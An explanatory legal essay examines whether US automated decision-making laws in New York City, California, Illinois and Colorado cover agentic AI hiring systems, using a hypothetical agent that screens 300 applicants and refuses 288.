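# Do agentic AI systems escape laws written for scoring and classification tools?

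## What is the difference between a scoring tool and an agent, and why does it matter to a statute?

Automated decision-making is the use of software to make, or help make, decisions about individual people, such as who gets a job interview, a loan, a flat or a welfare payment. European law has had a rule on it since the 1990s, and American cities, states and members of Congress began drafting their own in the late 2010s. The rules vary a lot, but most require an organisation to tell people it uses such software, check the software for bias, or offer a review by a human.

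For most of that period, the software took in data about a person and returned a number or a label, and somebody else decided what to do. An AI agent works towards a goal over many steps and acts on its own conclusions, through email, databases and web browsers. Whether the older rules apply to agents depends partly on how their definitions are worded and partly on what the people supervising the agents actually do.

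### One result or a loop

A scoring tool, the older kind of system, is software that takes in data about a person and returns one result, such as a score, class, ranking or recommendation. Software that calculates credit scores is a familiar example. The statistics may be very complicated, but the tool stops once it returns the result, and a human user then acts on it or ignores it.

An agent runs in a loop. A language model receives a goal, drafts a plan and calls a tool, such as a web search or a database query. It uses the result to choose the next step, and continues until it reaches the goal or somebody stops it. In *Mind the Gap*, Osmond and Jego (2026) compared eleven regulatory and policy frameworks and found no widely adopted, binding legal definition of such systems. They see the difference from ordinary AI as structural, because an agent repeats a cycle of reasoning, acting and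 observing instead of making a single pass through a model. On this account, a small, old model with permission to write to a database is highly agentic, while even the most advanced model has no agency if it only produces text.

They also deny that autonomy comes in degrees, which seems too strong. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (Zhao and Wei, 2026), a review of AI in recruitment, uses a five-level scale whose levels differ in ways a lawyer would care about. At the first level, software extracts or rewrites text. At the second it ranks a fixed pool of candidates, and at the third it gathers evidence in several stages and hands the case to a human. The system chooses its own searches and questions only from the fourth level up, and it can write to candidates or change records elsewhere only at the fifth. A brochure that calls a product "agentic" is weak evidence of its level,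 because a chain of fixed modules stays below the fourth level even if every module contains a language model, since nothing in the chain chooses what happens next.

Zhao and Wei coded 40 works, placing 24 at the ranking level and two at the top level. They picked the works by hand, so the counts don't cover the whole field, but most research on AI in hiring still appears to be about scoring tools. One of the two top-level works is a field experiment by Jabarian and Henkel, who randomly assigned 67,056 eligible applications, mostly for entry-level service jobs, to a human interviewer, an AI voice interviewer or a choice between them. The AI interviews led to more offers, more people starting work and better short-term retention than the human ones. However, human recruiters still evaluated the applicants and decided whom to hire, and none of the 40 works shows that an AI system can safely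 make the hiring decision.

### A vacancy with 300 applicants

Now suppose an employer tells an agent to fill a vacancy and leaves nearly all the work to it. (Later sections return to this example.) The agent turns the job advertisement into criteria, reads 300 applications, looks up public profiles, holds interviews by chat, and sorts the applicants into those to invite and those to refuse. This takes about 40 steps per applicant, or 12,000 in total. A recruiter approves the batch, and the agent then invites 12 people and sends 288 refusals.

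None of these functions is unusual. In its Tech Futures report on agentic AI, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, describes similar early agents that write the job description, filter applicants, hold first-round interviews by chatbot, book further interviews and give feedback.

With a scoring tool, the recruiter uploads the 300 applications for the same vacancy, and the tool only scores and ranks them. The recruiter then opens the top 30 or so, looks a few people up, phones some of them, settles on 12 and writes to everybody.

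Suppose a refused applicant wants to know what the machine contributed. A scoring tool produced one number from one CV on one date, but an agent took 40 logged steps, any of which may have led to the refusal. The agent may have merged two people with the same name or relied on an out-of-date page, both of which Zhao and Wei list among the failures that agents introduce. Or it may have treated "German an advantage" as a requirement when it first drew up the criteria. In that case, a good applicant without German was dropped early, and later steps could not reverse that, however careful they were.

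AI systems that are not agents can also influence a decision before it is made. *Resume-ing Control* (2026), a study of generative AI in recruiters' work, found that it shapes hiring by producing rubrics and job descriptions and by processing interviews and CVs. This influence is nearly invisible because each task looks low-level, while much of the law concentrates on the final decision.

The distinction is also less clear in practice, because an employer can connect a scoring tool directly to the refusal letter, so that everyone under 60 points gets one and nobody reads their applications. The ICO's *Recruitment rewired* (March 2026) drew on evidence from more than 30 employers and concluded that many employers with automated recruitment were probably making decisions with no meaningful human involvement. Most of the employers believed that their tools only supported decisions, according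 to a summary of the report by the law firm DLA Piper (2026). A scoring tool can therefore refuse people if the employer sets it up that way, while an agent needs no special set-up because acting is part of what the employer bought.

### Output, influence, subject

*A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) sensibly proposes that researchers on government distinguish two systems only where they differ in how they affect something of public value, such as whether a citizen can contest a decision. On that basis, it classes agentic systems separately from predictive models. The equivalent rule for a statute is narrower. The difference between a scoring tool and an agent matters if it changes whether the system falls within the statute's scope, which usually depends on three tests.

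The output test concerns the kind of result a system produces. Some laws list the results they cover, such as a score, a classification or a recommendation, while others use broad terms like "content" or "decisions".

The influence test concerns how far the system replaces or shapes a human decision. In analyzing American state bills, the Future of Privacy Forum (2024), a think tank, separates the operative term, the context, and the impact and role of the AI system, a division close to the one used here. It found that the required level of influence varies widely. In some bills the AI need only facilitate a decision, in others it must be a substantial factor, and in others it must be the controlling factor.

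The subject test concerns what the decision is about. Statutes often use the phrase "consequential decision" and then list the areas it covers, typically work, credit, housing, health care and education.

A law normally covers a system only if it meets all three tests. An agent that books meeting rooms without human involvement would pass any influence test but fail the subject test. A tool that scores job applicants passes the subject and output tests, but it fails the influence test if nobody looks at the scores. The hiring agent clearly passes the subject test, so if it falls outside a law, the reason is its output. Where a law covers only software that issues a score, classification or recommendation, the employer's lawyer can argue that the agent issued 288 refusals, and that a refusal is none of those things. That argument is weaker if the agent also produced a score during its 40 steps,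 which it very probably did.

European data protection law arranges the same elements differently. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) breaks Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's general data protection regulation, into four conditions: (1) a decision (2) based solely (3) on automated data processing, (4) with legal or similarly significant effects for the person. "Solely" is the strictest kind of influence test. The subject test depends on how serious the effect is rather than on a list of sectors, and the output test consists only of the word "decision".

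A system that falls outside one of these statutes may still be covered by other laws, such as those against discrimination, deception and invasion of privacy, which are older than CV-ranking tools. *Defining Technologies of our Time* (Cavello, Garcia and Tursman, 2026), a handbook on legal definitions of AI from the policy programme Aspen Digital, ends by arguing for sometimes leaving AI undefined and attaching duties to conduct or harm instead. An agent could not escape such rules because of the type of output it produces.

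### What the drafters had in front of them

The three tests fit a scoring tool well because the systems that had gone wrong were scoring and sorting systems. Cavello and colleagues trace almost every legal definition of AI to one of four families. Two, from a 2018 US defence statute and from the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, describe what AI can do. A third, from the EU AI Act, concerns general-purpose models. The fourth, "automated decision system" (ADS), goes back to the Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2019, a bill that never passed the US Congress, and covers systems according to their effect on decisions, whatever technology they use.

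The 2019 text covered any computational process that "makes a decision or facilitates human decision making" and affects consumers. In the handbook's chapters on this family, by Winters, Cavello and Richardson, Ben Winters recalls the stories circulating at the time. An Amazon hiring algorithm had produced discriminatory results, Joy Buolamwini had shown that popular facial recognition programs failed on black faces, and a federal case concerned the targeting of housing advertisements on Facebook. Cathy O'Neil's *Weapons of Math Destruction* (2016) and Virginia Eubanks's *Automating Inequality* (2018) had introduced a wide public to the idea of algorithmic harm, using examples that included credit scores and official risk scores. In nearly all of these cases, software sorted people and an institution acted on the result.

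The European approach is older but starts from a similar idea, that a machine informs a decision and a person ought to make it. In 1992 the European Commission accepted that data processing might aid a decision but added that "it cannot be the end of the matter". *Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting* (2025) identifies this remark as the rationale for the EU's first rule on automated decisions.

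Some drafters did imagine software acting alone. *What's in a name?* (Winters, 2022) includes in its survey of definitions a Washington State bill that gave as examples tools that generate "scores, predictions, classifications, or recommended actions". The list was not exhaustive, because the words "without limitation" preceded it, and the bill separately defined an "automated final decision system" that reaches conclusions with no human intervention. The 2019 federal bill covered making decisions as well as facilitating them. But the drafters do not seem to have pictured a system that also gathers its own evidence, interviews the person and posts the letter.

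The federal bill returned in 2022 with a new definition, covering computation "the result of which serves as a basis for a decision or judgment". B Cavello, who had advised the bill's sponsor, Senator Ron Wyden, explains that the old wording made software sound too much like a person. But the bill doesn't define "decision". If a decision is an outcome with consequences for someone, then 288 refusals are 288 decisions, but if it is a psychological process, a lawyer could argue that an agent never makes one. Cavello concedes that the language may need another look now that agents exist, though the original press release suggests that the sponsors meant to cover such systems. Congress did not pass this version either, and its sponsors reintroduced it in 2025.

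The bills' wording influenced proposals in Washington, Connecticut and California. In 2025, California's privacy regulator adapted the idea for its rules on automated decision-making technology (ADMT), but set a much higher threshold. The technology must replace or substantially replace human decision-making.

### Slipping through, or easier to catch

Two expectations about agents follow from this history, and they point in opposite directions.

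One view is that agents escape the older laws, because those laws assume a tool that advises and a person who acts, whereas an agent acts itself. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that agents break an assumption behind much AI regulation, that a system is static and affects the world through a human user. Forkast, a trade news site, applies the point to Colorado's law on automated decision-making technology (ADMT), which it reads as assuming that a human is in charge. It notes that a list of questions about the law, released in June 2026, never mentions autonomous agents. *Regulating AI Agents* is more careful. It accepts that most agents are AI systems within the EU AI Act and objects mainly that the Act's duties fit agents badly, which is a serious problem but a different one from agents escaping the law.

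The other expectation is that agents will be easier for these laws to cover, because they remove the human from the decision altogether. Employers have long been able to answer a claim about automated decisions by pointing to the person who made the final choice. Winters complains that the 2019 bill made this too easy, since a company could describe its process as less automated than it was. An employer that buys an agent to replace its recruiters will struggle to make that argument. The law firm Goodwin (2025) expects automated decision-making, which is already heavily regulated, to become the core function of agentic systems where it used to be peripheral, and the ICO lists a growing volume of automated decisions among the risks of agents. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) likewise holds that agents' distinctive features amplify risks that existing European rules already address in principle.

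The two sides are mostly discussing different tests. The argument that agents escape these laws is strongest on the output test, and the argument that agents are easier to cover is strongest on the influence test, so each could be right about a different statute.

The recruiter in the example complicates both tests. If a person has to approve the batch, the agent's work before that looks a lot like 300 recommendations, which makes the output test easier to meet. But the approval also lets the employer cite a human's involvement under the influence test, even if the recruiter spent only four seconds on it.

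## Does an agent issue a "score, classification, or recommendation"?

The best-known law that lists the outputs it covers is the City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021). It forbids employers to screen applicants with an "automated employment decision tool" unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. Employers must also give candidates who live in the city at least ten business days' notice. The definition covers any computational process, derived from machine learning, statistics, data analytics or AI, that "issues simplified output, including a score, classification, or recommendation". The process counts only if the employer uses that output to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making" about whom to take forward or promote.

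California has nearly the same definition in section 11546.45.5 of its Government Code, which orders an inventory of high-risk automated decision systems (ADS) in state agencies. It gives the same three examples but omits the word "substantially", so output that merely assists a human decision qualifies. California repeated this definition in SB 947, an employment law enacted on 30 September 2026 and effective from 1 July 2027.

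The main duties in the final text, which the news site CalMatters reproduces in *SB 947* (2026), apply only to discipline and dismissal. Employers may not rely solely on an ADS for either, and if they rely primarily on one, a person must corroborate the result. The June version of the bill, analysed in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947* (2026), was wider. It protected independent contractors as well as employees, and it barred employers from predicting workers' behaviour to make decisions about matters such as hiring and pay. The enacted law does not apply to the 288 refusals in the hiring example, but it would matter if the same employer later told an agent to monitor the staff and send dismissal letters.

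### Is the list closed?

An employer could argue that the hiring agent falls outside Local Law 144 because the law's definition of the tool introduces its list of outputs with only the word "including". The drafters wrote "including, but not limited to" when they listed exempt software, such as junk email filters, and used a similar phrase for the contents of a bias audit. If they left the extra words out of the definition on purpose, the list is complete, and it doesn't include a refusal.

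This argument is weak. American courts usually read "including" as introducing examples, with or without the extra words. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, took the same view in its 2023 rule. The rule adds tags and rankings, which aren't in the statute, and at one point ends its list with "etc."

However, the rule also limits simplified output to predictions, such as an applicant's likelihood of success in the job, and classifications, which are assignments to a group. This excludes the output of tools that only translate or transcribe. Even if the list is open, a court would expect an unlisted item to resemble the listed ones, which are all short assessments that somebody else can act on. The employer can therefore concede that the list is open and still argue that a refusal is a different kind of thing, because it is the act that follows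 the assessment.

The rule applies only if a computer at least partly identifies the inputs and their importance "in order to improve the accuracy of the prediction or classification". A lawyer could therefore also make a more technical argument that the rule doesn't cover an agent, because the developer trained its language model to predict text and nobody tuned it to predict job performance. But predicting text is still prediction, and an agent that decides which public profiles to look up is identifying its own inputs. DCWP also widened this part of the definition before adopting the rule, which makes a narrow reading harder to defend.

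### Refusal emails and booked interviews

The employer's better argument is that output is information, whereas a refusal changes the applicant's position. SB 947 offers some support for this, because it separately defines artificial intelligence as a system whose outputs can "influence physical or virtual environments", which sending an email surely does. The definition of an ADS is narrower and requires simplified output. If everything an AI system did counted as simplified output, that requirement would barely narrow the definition.

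The applicant can answer that a refusal, even one three paragraphs long, contains only one piece of information about her, that she isn't going any further. The agent's 40 steps could hardly be reduced to a simpler output. The agent put 12 people in one group and 288 in another, which is a classification in the rule's sense, and the letters report it. A booked interview also shows the applicant which group she is in, although it includes a time and a link.

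The New York rule strongly favours the applicant here. In its worked example, an employer wants a tool "to screen resumes and schedule interviews", and needs an audit first even though the tool does not make the final hiring decision. The rule also sets out separate audit methods for tools that select candidates and tools that score them. For a tool that selects, the auditor calculates the share of applicants selected from each group, then divides each group's rate by the highest rate. Suppose 150 men and 150 women applied for the vacancy, and the agent invited eight men and four women. The rates are 5.3% and 2.7%, so the ratio for women is 0.5. The auditor can calculate this from the invitations and refusals, without any scores.

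DCWP's guide for employers, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), omits the phrase "simplified output" from its summary of the definition. The summary describes a tool that uses AI or similar techniques, helps employers make employment decisions, and substantially assists or replaces discretion. The hiring agent easily fits that description. An employer could fairly reply that neither a guide nor an example in a rule can widen what the City Council enacted. California has no such rule accompanying its definition.

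Another objection is that almost any act implies a classification, so "simplified output" would exclude nothing if a completed act always counted. Even a thermostat classifies a room as cold before it turns on the heating. The exemptions partly answer this objection. Both definitions exempt spam filters, firewalls and antivirus software, which sort things and then act on the result without asking anyone. California would have had little reason to exempt them if software that sorts and acts could never be an ADS. This isn't conclusive, because the same list exempts calculators and databases, and drafters often exempt things out of caution. But a thermostat is outside the definition anyway, since it neither assists nor replaces a discretionary human decision.

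California's SB 947 has a second definition that supports arguments on both sides. It defines "ADS output" as any information, predictions, recommendations, decisions or conclusions that an ADS generates. An applicant or employee can argue that the Legislature must have thought an ADS could make decisions. An employer can argue that the Legislature knew how to write "decisions" and chose to leave it out of the definition that determines which systems the law covers.

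The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described ADS as typically predictive AI and contrasted predictive with generative AI, which suggests that an agent built on a language model may not qualify. But the committee's examples include hotel software that sends housekeepers instructions in real time, reorders their tasks and reassigns work as guests check in. That software directs workers itself rather than only giving a manager a score. The committee analyzed an earlier version of the bill, but that version defined an ADS in substantially the same way.

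### A ranking that nobody sees

If a court decides that a refusal is not simplified output, the applicant can still point to the agent's earlier working notes. These very probably contain a score, a ranking or a line such as "weak match, reject", all of which are either on the list of "score, classification, or recommendation" or close to it.

The employer can then argue that the agent never "issued" its notes, because to issue something normally means to send it out, and the notes never left the agent. The recruiter saw a batch of names, and the applicants saw letters. The wording of SB 947 again supports the employer, because it uses "generated" for ADS output and "issues" for the simplified output that makes a system an ADS. Courts tend to assume that different words in a statute have different meanings.

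However, the definitions cover any computational process, and a single call to a language model is one. The model returns a ranking to the program that runs the agent, and the program uses it to choose the next step. On this view, the model issues the ranking to that program, even if the ranking never leaves the agent. The New York rule also refers to techniques that "generate" a prediction or classification, which doesn't require anyone to read it.

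The applicant has the stronger argument, mainly because the employer's would let it avoid the law by combining scoring and letter-writing in one product. That would be strange, because when an employer connects a separate scoring tool directly to its refusal letters, nobody reads those scores either, yet the tool replaces a human decision in exactly the way the definitions describe.

But the applicant needs evidence. An agent could read her CV and reject her without recording a ranking, or the employer might delete the notes. She would then have to argue instead that the refusal itself is a classification.

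This agent would be harder to bring within the definition if it stopped after the interviews and gave the recruiter a page of prose on each applicant, with no score or advice. The employer could then argue with some force that a summary is neither a prediction nor a classification, though the recruiter might still follow the summary's tone closely. The New York law also does not cover recruiting people who have not yet applied. According to DCWP, the audit and notice duties do not apply when an employer uses a tool to scan a bank of CVs or invite applications. An agent that both searched for candidates and judged them could therefore pass over thousands of people during the search without an audit.

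Even if the law covers an agent, an audit may not find the agent's mistakes. The city's audit compares results by sex, race and ethnicity, so it would catch the misreading of "German an advantage" only if the error affected those groups differently.

### How an employer can weigh its way out

Winning the argument about outputs is not enough in New York, because the 2023 rule gives "substantially assist or replace" a narrow meaning. The employer must do one of the following:

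- rely solely on the simplified output, with no other factors considered
- give the output more weight than any other criterion
- use the output to overrule conclusions from other factors, including a human decision

Suppose an employer gives a tool's recommendation 30% of the weight, the hiring manager's opinion 35% and a work sample 35%. The law does not apply as long as the tool never overrules the other two. It also does not apply if the recommendation and the manager's opinion count for half each, since the recommendation then weighs no more than the opinion. At 51%, the employer needs an audit. Few recruiters assign percentages like this, so in practice whether the law applies depends on how the employer describes its own process. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of the law's first months, points out that two employers with identical software can therefore have different legal duties.

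In *New York Lawmakers Aim to Close Loopholes*, the law firm Fisher Phillips tells employers that they can properly consider themselves outside the law as long as human managers play the predominant role. The firm also describes state bills that would have closed this gap.

This defence is harder to use honestly with an agent, because the agent has already combined the CVs, interviews and public profiles into its result, and a recruiter who sees only the finished batch has nothing separate to weigh against it. The employer could instead argue that the agent produced dozens of small outputs for each applicant and that none outweighed the others, but the final division into 12 and 288 is also an output, and the recruiter relied on it. The employer can still claim that the recruiter also considered the manager's wishes and the team's needs, which a rejected applicant would struggle to disprove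 from outside.

California's definition has no equivalent rule, and any assistance to a human decision satisfies it. But SB 947's duty to corroborate depends on whether the employer relied "primarily" on the output.

### Definitions without the list

California also has a definition that avoids most of these arguments. The California Civil Rights Council (2024) proposed rules under the state's employment discrimination law that defined an ADS as any computation that "makes decisions or facilitates human decision-making" with consequences for applicants or employees. The final regulations keep this approach. *Civil Rights Council Secures Approval for Regulations to Protect Against Employment Discrimination* (2025) gives their effective date as 1 October 2025. An agent that refuses 288 people makes decisions, or facilitates them if the recruiter really decides, so the definition covers it even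 if no ranking ever left its notes.

The two Californian definitions are easy to confuse. CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026), an employment law firm's guide to SB 947, calls the bill's definition very broad and says it covers processes that make decisions or facilitate human ones. That wording matches the Council's regulations, but SB 947 itself uses "simplified output". An employer who reads only the guide will therefore think the bill clearly covers agents. Whether it does is still open to argument, although an employer that assumes so will be on the safe side.

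Illinois's HB 3773, which has applied since 1 January 2026, defines AI by a broad and open set of outputs that includes content and decisions as well as predictions and recommendations, and it expressly includes generative AI. An agent's emails are content even if they are not decisions, so the employer has little room to argue that the agent's output falls outside the definition. The law prohibits using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect and requires employers to give notice that they use it (Cunningham and Witt, 2026, *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*). Illinois postponed its rulemaking in June 2026 and has yet to settle what the notice must contain. Connecticut's SB5, which starts to apply to employment tools in October 2027, refers simply to "output" and focuses on how far that output influences the decision.

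The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026), which orders a study of how algorithmic tools affect employees, reuses the city's 2021 definition without revising it.

### What happened in New York

So far, New York employers have mostly not needed to argue about whether their tools issue a "score, classification, or recommendation." For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in late 2023, spending up to half an hour on each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 26 firms that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One employer had published an audit with a long disclaimer saying its tool was not covered.

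The title refers to the students' inability to tell whether an employer without an audit was breaking the law, used no such tool, or had decided that its managers' opinions counted for more than the tool's output. Nobody outside the company can tell, so the study could count compliance but not violations. The sample consisted largely of firms that hire Cornell graduates, and the study dates from a time when vendors did not appear to offer tools that completely replaced human discretion. The study provides little evidence about agents, but quite a lot about what employers do when they get to decide whether a definition covers them.

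The New York State Comptroller audited DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the results in December 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies. They also made test calls to the city's complaint line, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. According to Cunningham and Witt, DCWP did not consistently ask the city's technology office for help deciding whether a tool met the definition, although it had arranged to do so and admitted that its expertise was limited.

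These numbers are bad, but they probably understate the problem with the law's scope. Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the 32 companies came from lists of employers that had already published bias audits, so almost all of them had at least acted as if the law applied. Neither the city nor the Comptroller systematically checked the much larger group that had published nothing, which is where an employer with an unaudited agent would be.

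DCWP accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another. It promised to consult the technology office and to ask for demonstrations of tools, which would help with an agent. But it declined to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, which is a serious gap because applicants often can't know what software rejected them. In June 2025, then-commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga had told the City Council that her agency was not expert in AI and had not received a significant number of complaints (*Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, 2025).

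The department has since changed direction. Its new commissioner, Sam Levine, used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, and the mayor has given him more money and staff. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), the law firm's November warning to clients, lists algorithmic decision-making among his early priorities and advises companies to make an inventory of their automated employment tools.

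No court appears to have ruled on whether an agent issues simplified output. No case can arise under SB 947 until July 2027. New York City's Local Law 144 gives applicants no new right to sue, though it leaves their other rights intact, so the city would most likely have to bring a case before a court could rule on the law's wording.

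## Do laws that ask how much the machine influenced a decision reach agents?

In Colorado, an employer would gain little by arguing that a refusal is not an output. Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which Governor Jared Polis signed on 14 May 2026, regulates automated decision-making technology (ADMT) from 1 January 2027. It covers software that turns personal data into output used to make, guide or assist a decision about an individual. The Act names five kinds of output, including scores and recommendations, and adds "or other information", which covers a refusal email or a page of prose about an applicant.

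In Colorado, a "consequential decision" includes any "decision, determination, or action" that relates to a person's selection for a job. The employer could still argue, as in New York, that the refusal is an act rather than information, but the refusal would then be the consequential decision, and the agent's earlier scores and notes would be the output behind it. The drafters may well have pictured a human in charge, as Forkast assumes, but neither definition requires a human to decide anything.

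The law applies to seven fields: education, employment, housing, finance, insurance, health care and essential government services. In employment, it covers only work that creates, or may create, an employer-employee relationship, so it does not cover an agent that picks freelancers.

### What Colorado repealed

The new law replaces the Colorado AI Act of 2024, which never took effect. The legal blog Byte Back (2026) explains that the 2024 Act was the first comprehensive state AI law in the United States and that it imposed a duty of reasonable care on developers and deployers of "high-risk" AI systems. The Act covered systems that made a consequential decision or were a "substantial factor" in one. It also required companies to run risk-management programmes and carry out impact assessments.

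Businesses objected to the breadth of those duties. Ballard Spahr's *Colorado rewrites its landmark AI law* (2026) describes attempts to amend the Act over two years and three legislative sessions, during which the legislature postponed its start to 30 June 2026. In March 2026 a state working group published a replacement bill. According to the history in the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), sponsors introduced the bill on 1 May, the Senate passed it by 34 votes to 1 and the House by 57 to 6, and Polis signed it 13 days after its introduction.

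The law firm Davis Polk, in *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act* (2026), calls the new Act "decidedly narrower", mainly because it drops the duty of care, the risk programmes and the impact assessments. An employer that uses a covered system must now give notice beforehand and keep records for three years. Within 30 days of refusing an applicant, it must explain what role the system played. The applicant can then ask to correct wrong data and to have a human reconsider the decision, "to the extent commercially reasonable". The 2024 Act would have required the employer to look for discrimination before using an agent to screen 300 applicants. The new Act demands much less of the employer, though the 288 rejected applicants still benefit from learning afterwards that an agent was involved.

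### When the output matters enough

These duties apply only if the employer uses the technology to "materially influence" a consequential decision. Under the Act, the output must be a "non-de minimis factor" (roughly, more than a trivial one) in the decision and must also affect the outcome, for instance by ranking people or narrowing the options. Incidental, trivial and clerical uses don't count.

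An unattended hiring agent meets both conditions, because only its output affects who gets an interview. The definition of ADMT includes output used to "make" a decision, and the section on developers applies to systems used "to make consequential decisions". The text therefore doesn't support the argument that a "factor" must feed into a decision somebody else makes, which would exclude output that is itself the decision. Even if it did, the agent works in steps, and its ranking of an applicant is plainly a factor in the refusal it sends her.

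The recruiter who approves the batch is a harder case, and the attorney general's rules matter here. The Act lets him write presumptions and examples to clarify "materially influence". In August 2026, the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) offered two versions. Under the stricter one, employers could disregard an output only if its impact was "trifling, trivial, or incidental", however much weight other factors carried. Under the lenient one, an output could be de minimis whenever it was not a "substantial factor", for example because independent information played a significantly larger role. The Department's October draft adopted the lenient version, which brings back the phrase "substantial factor" from the repealed Act.

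Under both versions, the state presumes that an output influenced a decision if the output is a ranking, score, recommendation or similar inference about a person, and the decision-maker saw it and reached a result consistent with it. The employer then has to prove otherwise. Jordan Crenshaw of the US Chamber of Commerce strongly objected in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (2026), arguing that the presumption confuses correlation with causation, since it catches a trained reviewer who reaches the same conclusion as the tool on independent grounds. Crenshaw argued that it would therefore weaken the incentive to have humans review anything.

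He has a point about the careful reviewer. But an outsider can't tell whether a reviewer who always agrees with the machine has read the files. Only the employer has the evidence to show this, so it seems reasonable to make the employer produce it.

The attorney general adopted the rules on 19 November 2026 and kept the presumption. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), a newsletter for recruiters, quotes an example from the adopted text. A hiring manager reviews work samples, interviews every candidate and also looks at each candidate's AI score. The state still presumes that the score mattered, but the manager can probably rebut this with evidence of the review. A manager who just hires the top name on a ranked list has no evidence to rebut it with. The evidence that helps an employer includes an independent review of substantial other information, enough time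 to do it, and the authority and expertise to disagree. A decision that contradicts the output also helps, which gives employers a reason to overrule the machine occasionally just to create that evidence.

The recruiter who approved 300 cases in four seconds has no such evidence. She could get some by reading the CVs herself, but at three minutes each that would take 15 hours, and it is most of the work the employer bought the agent to avoid. The CVs are clearly independent of the agent's output. The interviews are less so, because the applicants were answering questions the agent chose. The public profiles are even less independent, because the agent decided which ones to look up and which person each belonged to.

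The presumption fits an unattended agent rather badly. As Staney quotes it, it applies to output that the deployer (here, the employer) reviewed before or during the decision, and with an unattended agent there was no such review. This shouldn't help the employer, because the presumption only makes influence easier to prove, and that is easy anyway when the agent did everything. But the wording suggests that the drafters were thinking of a score on a recruiter's screen.

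Hard cut-offs raise a further problem. Crenshaw notes that the October draft let employers rebut the presumption by pointing to a consistently applied cut-off, such as a minimum grade. An agent that mistakenly treats German as compulsory would apply that cut-off consistently. But the agent set the cut-off, not the employer, so the employer would be using the agent's output to show that the output didn't matter. The August version of the presumption expressly included output that "sets a threshold".

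### Exclusions an agent might use

The Act has a long list of exclusions, and an employer with an agent would look there first. The most promising removes from the definition of ADMT any tool that an individual uses "solely to summarize, organize, translate, draft, route, or present information" for human review. (The Act actually says "human review of administrative processing", where "of" looks like a slip for "or".)

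The full hiring agent fails this test easily, because it also interviews people and rejects them. The employer might try describing the agent one step at a time, since most of its 40 steps, such as summarising a CV, drafting a letter or routing a file, would pass if each were a separate product. But the employer uses the agent as one tool to fill a vacancy. The Act also treats a component as "part of" a covered system, which implies that a court should look at the whole system.

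New York's law may well miss the version that only writes a file on each applicant, with no score, ranking or advice. In Colorado the file is "other information", so this version meets the basic definition, but two exclusions may still exempt it. One is the exclusion for summarising tools. The other says that using ADMT to summarise or present information for human review is not a consequential decision, provided the system produces no "score, ranking, recommendation, classification, prediction, or other inference" that materially influences the outcome. The list of outputs that Colorado seemed to have abandoned therefore still matters, because the second exclusion depends on it.

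The exclusion depends largely on the meaning of "other inference", which the August draft defined as "any opinion, characterization, or non-objective conclusion". A file that lists an applicant's past jobs and quotes her interview answers contains none of these. But if the file adds that she "communicates clearly but seems unsure about logistics", that is a characterisation, and the employer loses the exclusion if it influenced the recruiter. Language models produce remarks like this almost by default, so an employer that wants the exclusion would need to prohibit them and check that the agent leaves them out.

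A strictly factual file can still seriously harm an applicant. Suppose the agent confuses her with a namesake and reports that a previous employer dismissed her for theft. The report is false, but it is still a statement of fact. She could argue that the exclusion doesn't apply, because matching a profile to a person is itself a kind of inference. If she lost that argument, she would also lose the Act's right to correct factual errors, which exists only where a covered system influenced the decision, and would have to rely on other laws.

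The Act also excludes chat systems that give people information, answer questions or generate other content. The exclusion applies only if nobody has contracted, marketed, configured or intended the system for use in a consequential decision, and an acceptable use policy prohibits such use. A chatbot on the careers page that answers questions about holidays and salary can qualify. The hiring agent also interviews applicants by chat, but it cannot qualify because the employer configured it for hiring.

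An employer might build the agent from a general-purpose chatbot whose terms forbid hiring decisions. Those terms satisfy the policy condition, but the employer plainly intends the forbidden use, so the exclusion fails and the employer must comply. The chatbot's developer has a much lighter obligation, because it owes documentation only for uses that it marketed, configured, sold or licensed the system for. The applicant would then get a less detailed explanation, because the employer has to pass on only the system details it receives from the developer.

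Most commercial agents involve at least one more company, which buys access to a language model and sells a finished hiring product. The Colorado Department of Law's August draft rules, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), call this company a "midstream developer". It would have to obtain whatever documentation the model's maker is required to provide and pass it to the employer.

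The Act also excludes routine business processes. Its examples include "routine scheduling", "communication of decisions" and "workflow management", which sound a lot like the agent's last few steps. But the exclusion applies only to processes that do not materially influence selection or denial. If a recruiter has really chosen the 12 people, an agent that books their interviews and writes to the other 288 is only communicating her decision. The employer can't rely on the exclusion if the agent made the choice, even though the refusals went out as routine emails. Scheduling can also fall outside the exclusion, because an agent that offers only weekday mornings and closes the file of anyone who doesn't reply within a day is rejecting people.

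Two other exclusions may leave larger gaps. The Act does not count advertising or "search" as consequential decisions, so it probably does not cover an agent that chooses who sees a vacancy. If a court reads "search" broadly, the Act probably also does not cover an agent that looks for promising people who never applied. The Act also excludes activities relating to fraud-prevention technology, including identity verification, and an employer could invoke this exclusion when its agent rejects an applicant as a suspected fake. The exclusion ends with the words "required under state or federal law". If those words limit the whole exclusion, most employers' checks would not qualify. If they limit only the last item, an employer may owe no explanation to a real applicant whom its agent mistakes for an impostor.

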